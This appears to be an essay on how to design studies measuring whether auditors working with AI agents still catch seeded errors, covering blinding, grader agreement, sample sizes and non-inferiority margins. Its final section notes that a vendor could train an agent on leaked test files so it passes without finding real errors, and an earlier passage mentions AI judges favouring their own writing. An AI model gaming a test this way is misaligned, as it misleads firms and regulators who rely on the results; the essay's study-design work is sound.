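The design also favours each side in some ways. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the people who wrote the tasks also produced the human work, so they knew exactly what the request meant. But the models received unusually complete instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks also left out work that requires talking to other people, which auditors do constantly.

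Models have done worse when instructions were less complete. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as planning research projects, where the models had to gather context themselves. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking schemes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. These tasks are not audits, and Epoch compared the models with a standard rather than with a person's unlabelled work.

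GDPval is therefore good evidence that agents can match professionals on short, clearly specified tasks, but weak evidence that they can do so on a whole audit. It doesn't measure whether people with AI find as many errors as people without it, or whether they notice unsupported citations, because the graders compared finished work rather than searching it for planted mistakes.

### Hiding the author and scoring consistently

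Removing a name from a document does not always hide who wrote it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the writing unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised these habits could score the work higher or lower because an AI wrote it.

In an audit study, both arms could fill in the same template, with fixed fields for the procedure, source, amount and conclusion. A copy editor outside the study could then standardise the wording, but should not improve unclear reasoning, because clarity is part of a workpaper's quality. Researchers would also have to remove timestamps, since a revenue workpaper completed in ten minutes obviously came from an agent.

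After the grading, the researchers should ask each grader to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each workpaper. If half the guesses are right, the blinding probably worked. If 80% are right, it probably failed, and the scores may partly reflect the graders' opinions about AI. Graders may also guess from quality, for instance by assuming careless work came from an AI, so the researchers should ask them to explain each guess.

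Graders also disagree, and two experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. This matters more than usual in a study meant to show that a new method is no worse, because random grading mistakes make the arms look more alike. Careless grading could therefore make a bad agent look acceptable. Suppose one arm really finds 90% of errors and the other 80%. If graders wrongly score 15% of the results in each arm, the measured rates will be 78% and 71%, and the gap will shrink from 10 points to 7.

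Clear scoring rules reduce this problem. Researchers can also include some workpapers from a deliberately weakened agent. If the graders cannot tell that these workpapers are worse, the study is not sensitive enough to show that the real agent's work is acceptable.

AI judges are cheaper than experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) repeated GDPval with a model as the judge, hid who had produced each piece of work and balanced the order in which the two pieces appeared. Three AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. But they could agree because they make the same mistakes, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite research finding that models recognise and favour their own writing. AI judges are useful for frequent tests, but a study used to decide how much people review should use human experts.

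### Testing people with and without an agent

To test whether auditors find as many errors when they use an AI agent, researchers would randomly assign them to work with or without one on files that contain the same seeded errors. The auditors would know whether they had an agent, but the people scoring their findings need not. Suppose one seeded error is a missing discount, and an auditor writes, "Price looks low, check the side letter." A scorer has to decide whether that note counts as finding the error, and should make the same decision whether or not the auditor had an agent.

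Researchers would need fewer auditors if each one worked on some files with the agent and on others without it, because comparing auditors with themselves largely removes the effect of differences in skill. Half should start with the agent and half without, in case habits from the first session carry over. But if auditors who have just used an agent search less carefully by hand afterwards, the study would understate the harm, and separate groups would be safer.

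The study should also test the agent alone, to show whether people add to its findings or lose some of them.

The small DiscoveryAgent trial is the nearest existing test, but only the people with the audit agent received the research records. An audit study would need to give both groups the same documents.

### A test of whether reviewers check citations

Yoo's shuffled-evidence test used a language model as the auditor. In a version for people, researchers would give reviewers findings with citations attached, but replace some of the evidence with evidence from another case in the same format. Reviewers would accept each finding, reject it or ask for better evidence.

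The design should separate bad evidence from bad conclusions by using four kinds of item:

| | Evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence comes from another case |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion is correct** | Reviewer should accept | Reviewer should ask for better evidence |
| **Conclusion is wrong** | Not possible if the evidence is complete | Reviewer should reject or investigate |

The lower left cell needs a substitute, such as genuine evidence that is relevant but incomplete. An invoice and the main contract might support the price, while a side letter that nobody cited grants a discount. Reviewers who read only the cited documents would accept this item, so it tests whether reviewers look beyond those documents.

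The most informative items pair a correct conclusion with the wrong evidence. A reviewer who knows that the customer has paid may accept the match without looking at the document. That does no harm here, but a reviewer with the same habit would also let through the insolvent customer's debt.

Some replacements should be hard to spot, such as last year's contract with the right customer instead of a contract with a different customer's name on it. If the study used only easy replacements, a high detection rate would not show that reviewers catch subtle errors. Researchers could also randomly vary whether reviewers are told that a person or an AI wrote the finding, as in the experiment with Greek teachers, to see whether the label changes how carefully reviewers check.

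Unlike Yoo's reviewers, the auditors should not get a reference brief or a specific question about misuse.

### Rare errors and how people search

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for target objects in images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped images of known breast cancers into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they saw the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer.

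People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger signs before they report one. The size of the effect may differ between reading contracts and scanning images, but the same causes could apply to an auditor who has just approved 200 correct matches. Half of the answers in the Microsoft experiment on agents' logs were wrong, so its 54% detection rate may overstate the share of errors that auditors would catch when perhaps 3% of items are wrong.

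A study could plant errors at about the rate at which they really occur and not tell reviewers the rate, but this takes a lot of reviewer time. If 3% of items contain errors, a reviewer has to check about 667 items to encounter 20 errors, which takes about 22 hours at two minutes an item. Checking enough items to encounter 20 errors would take only 80 minutes if half of them contained errors.

Researchers could compromise by using a realistic error rate for most of the study and giving some reviewers files with many more errors. Comparing the two groups would show how much a high error rate inflates detection. Later studies could then save money by using the files with more errors and adjusting the results. Researchers should check whether the adjustment is the same with and without AI, because people may be less likely to search the remaining items when an agent highlights suspicious ones.

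### An answer key that favours neither arm

Someone outside both arms of the study has to decide what the correct answers are. If the researchers treated the original human audit as correct, they would record a false alarm whenever an agent found something the original team had missed. An answer key from another AI system could similarly favour the agents.

Seeded errors solve part of this problem, because the researchers know where they put them. But real files also contain errors that nobody planted. Before the study, independent auditors with plenty of time should examine the files and list these errors. Afterwards, other independent auditors should judge any reported error that was neither seeded nor listed, without knowing which arm reported it.

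The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. Researchers could draw some from past audits, such as sales recorded in the wrong year, and others from agents' logs, such as treating a client's own spreadsheet as proof of payment. A study that used only human mistakes would not test whether reviewers catch the mistakes agents make. If a language model invented the errors, a similar model might find them more easily than real ones.

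A single expert's opinion is not a reliable answer key. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine cases that GPT-5 had lost, the experts preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of the new ratings.

### Reviewers who know they are watched

Auditors who know that researchers will count their mistakes may open more documents than usual. This raises detection in both arms of the study, but perhaps not equally. An auditor working without AI always has to read the contract to do the task, while one with an agent can skip it on a normal day and read it when researchers are watching. The study could then understate how much auditors over-rely on the agent in their normal work.

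A study could run the test inside ordinary work over several months. Auditors would agree in advance that some of their files may contain seeded errors, but would not know when. Someone outside the team would keep a list of the errors and remove them all before anyone relied on the results. Copies of completed audits are safer to use than live ones, since a seeded error left in a live file could cause the misstatement the audit is meant to catch.

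The researchers should also compare reviewers' behaviour during the study with their behaviour before it. If reviewers normally open 10% of source documents but open 40% during the study, the measured detection rate is closer to the best they can achieve than to their usual rate. Logging which documents reviewers open requires the same privacy safeguards as any other monitoring of staff.

### How many errors and reviewers

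A study meant to show that people with AI find as many errors must first define "as many". The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, at which a new method still counts as no worse than the old one. The number of seeded errors needed in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected detection rates in the two arms, and δ is the margin. The 1.96 gives an agent that is worse by the full margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives one that is equally good an 80% chance. If both arms detect 90% of errors and the margin is 5 percentage points, each arm needs about 566 seeded errors.

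This assumes that every result is independent, but one reviewer's results tend to be correlated because some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer sees 20 errors and the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.05, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. Each arm then needs about 1,104 errors and 56 reviewers, so the study needs 112 reviewers in total.

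| Expected detection rate | Margin | Errors per arm, if independent | Errors per arm, with correlation | Reviewers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 566 | 1,104 | 56 |
| 90% | 10 points | 142 | 277 | 14 |
| 60% | 5 points | 1,507 | 2,939 | 147 |
| 60% | 10 points | 377 | 736 | 37 |

The 90% rate is optimistic. Reviewers in the experiments on agents' logs and on scientific papers found between about a third and just over half of the errors, so a realistic study may need a number of reviewers closer to those in the lower rows. Giving each reviewer more work helps less than one might expect. With 40 errors each instead of 20, the study in the top row would still need 42 reviewers per arm.

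The study must also use many different errors. If all 56 reviewers in an arm saw the same 20 errors, that arm would produce 1,120 results, but they would show only how people handle those 20. Researchers should build a pool of several hundred errors and give each reviewer a different selection, balanced so that the same errors appear in both arms.

At a realistic error rate of 3%, 112 reviewers would spend about 2,500 hours on the study. That is a lot for a university team but manageable for several large audit firms working together, especially if the result determines how they review thousands of audits.

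The citation test can be smaller if it only needs to estimate how often reviewers accept unsupported evidence. If they accept it about 10% of the time, 14 reviewers who each see 20 replaced citations would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points.

A perfect score on a small test can be weak evidence. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the legal software company Legora planted four errors in a set of accounts and that GPT-6 Astra found all of them, including a £500,000 gap in the revenue note. A model that finds four out of four errors could still have a true detection rate as low as 47%.

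By the rule of three, if a method makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of the largest misstatements, a firm would need them to catch about 300 in a row. With one miss, it would need about 475 cases. Even a method with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300, so a firm that sets this test should expect many good systems to fail it.

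### Outcomes and margins to fix in advance

The researchers should publish their outcomes and margins before they collect any data, so that they can't choose the most flattering measure afterwards. In the DiscoveryAgent trial, two correct measures gave effects of different sizes. Queen and colleagues reported that people with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors per person, and that the share of their reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high.

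An audit study needs at least four outcomes:

- **Missed material misstatements.** This should be the main outcome, because it decides whether investors receive a wrong opinion. Researchers should report small errors separately, so that finding ten trivial ones cannot make up for missing the £1.2 million debt.
- **False alarms.** An auditor who flagged every invoice would miss nothing. In a simulation by Theodoro and Theodoro, flagging everything led to an average loss of 28,367 reais, more than the 23,617 from filing the documents unchecked.
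- **Unsupported citations accepted.** The study should count these even when the conclusion is right, because the next reviewer may rely on the citation.
- **Time.** This should include review and correction. In GDPval, GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals. Once Patwardhan and colleagues allowed 109 minutes for a person to review each result, and added the time to redo work that did not beat the professional's, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast.

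An average score can hide rare but serious errors. In GDPval, experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 outputs that lost to human work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is less than 2% of all its outputs, but an audit firm with thousands of clients could not ignore it.

Setting the margin means deciding how many more missed errors are acceptable. A 5-point margin would allow detection to fall from 90% to 85%, which means people would miss 50% more errors. If 20 in every 1,000 audits contained a material misstatement, the number missed would rise from two to three. Audit firms save money if the margin is generous, but investors bear much of the loss, so a regulator or an independent panel that includes investors should set the margin.

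Requiring a pass on every outcome prevents a firm from accepting missed misstatements in exchange for speed, but it also makes the study harder to pass. If an agent that is good enough has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent outcomes, it will pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising the chance for each outcome to 95% raises the overall chance to 81%, but it also increases the basic sample for detection from 566 errors per arm to about 936.

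### Results that would change how much people review

With the planned sample, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the measured difference in detection rates. Suppose auditors with the agent have an error detection rate 1 point lower than auditors without it. The interval would then run from 4.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher, which is entirely within the 5-point margin. If the other outcomes also pass, the firm can use the agent with the amount of review tested in the study.

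The study's results still could not justify less review, because the auditors in it carried out full review. That would require another arm in which auditors checked, for instance, every revenue and receivables item but only a random sample of the rest. If the results in that arm also stayed within the margin on missed misstatements and unsupported citations, the firm could safely adopt the lighter method for similar clients.

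Suppose auditors with the agent find 3 points fewer errors, with an interval from 6.5 fewer to 0.5 more. The agent might be acceptable or might be worse than the margin allows. The firm should keep full review, add more review in the areas where people missed the most errors, and collect more data. It would be a mistake to pass the agent because the difference is "not statistically significant", since a study with very few reviewers would almost never find a significant difference.

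Extra review is also the right response to a specific weakness. If reviewers pass the test overall but accept a quarter of the citations to last year's contracts, the firm could require them to open each cited contract and record its date. It should then test whether that works.

If auditors with the agent find 9 percentage points fewer of the seeded errors, with an interval from 12.5 to 5.5 fewer, the firm should stop using the agent for that task. It should also stop if reviewers repeatedly miss large misstatements that people without AI catch, even when the average looks acceptable. The firm could try again with a redesigned tool or review method, but it would need a new test with new seeded errors.

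An agent that fails a test on revenue might still pass one on checking that a ledger is complete. The researchers should name these tests in advance and make each one large enough to give a reliable result, because anyone who divides the data into enough groups will find one where the agent looks good by chance.

### When a model update makes the result stale

A study tests a particular combination of model, reasoning setting, instructions, document tools and review screen, and changing any of these can change the result. A newer model is not always better at the same work. In its own version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra also took 24 steps per task at its highest setting, compared with 45 for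 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models change faster than researchers can recruit auditors. The best published GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months, so a year-long study would probably describe an agent that firms had already replaced.

After each update, a firm can run the new agent on the study's files without human reviewers, which costs less than repeating the full study, and compare its errors with the old agent's. If the new agent makes the same kinds of error about as often and presents them in the same way, the earlier results on human reviewers probably still apply. The firm needs to test reviewers again if the agent makes new kinds of error or explains its errors more persuasively.

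Even a clear improvement in the agent can require a new test with human reviewers. Suppose the old agent got 10% of items wrong and reviewers caught 90% of those errors, which left 1% of items wrong. The new agent gets only 3% wrong, but its errors are rarer and subtler, so reviewers catch 60% of them. That leaves 1.2% of items wrong, slightly more than before.

The study's files must stay secret for these repeat tests to work. OpenAI found that it could raise an experimental model's GDPval score by training it for the benchmark. A vendor that obtained the seeded files could likewise train its agent on them, and the agent might then find every planted discount without getting better at finding real ones. The organisation that holds the files should be independent of both the vendors and the audit firms, add new errors regularly, and retire any that become public.
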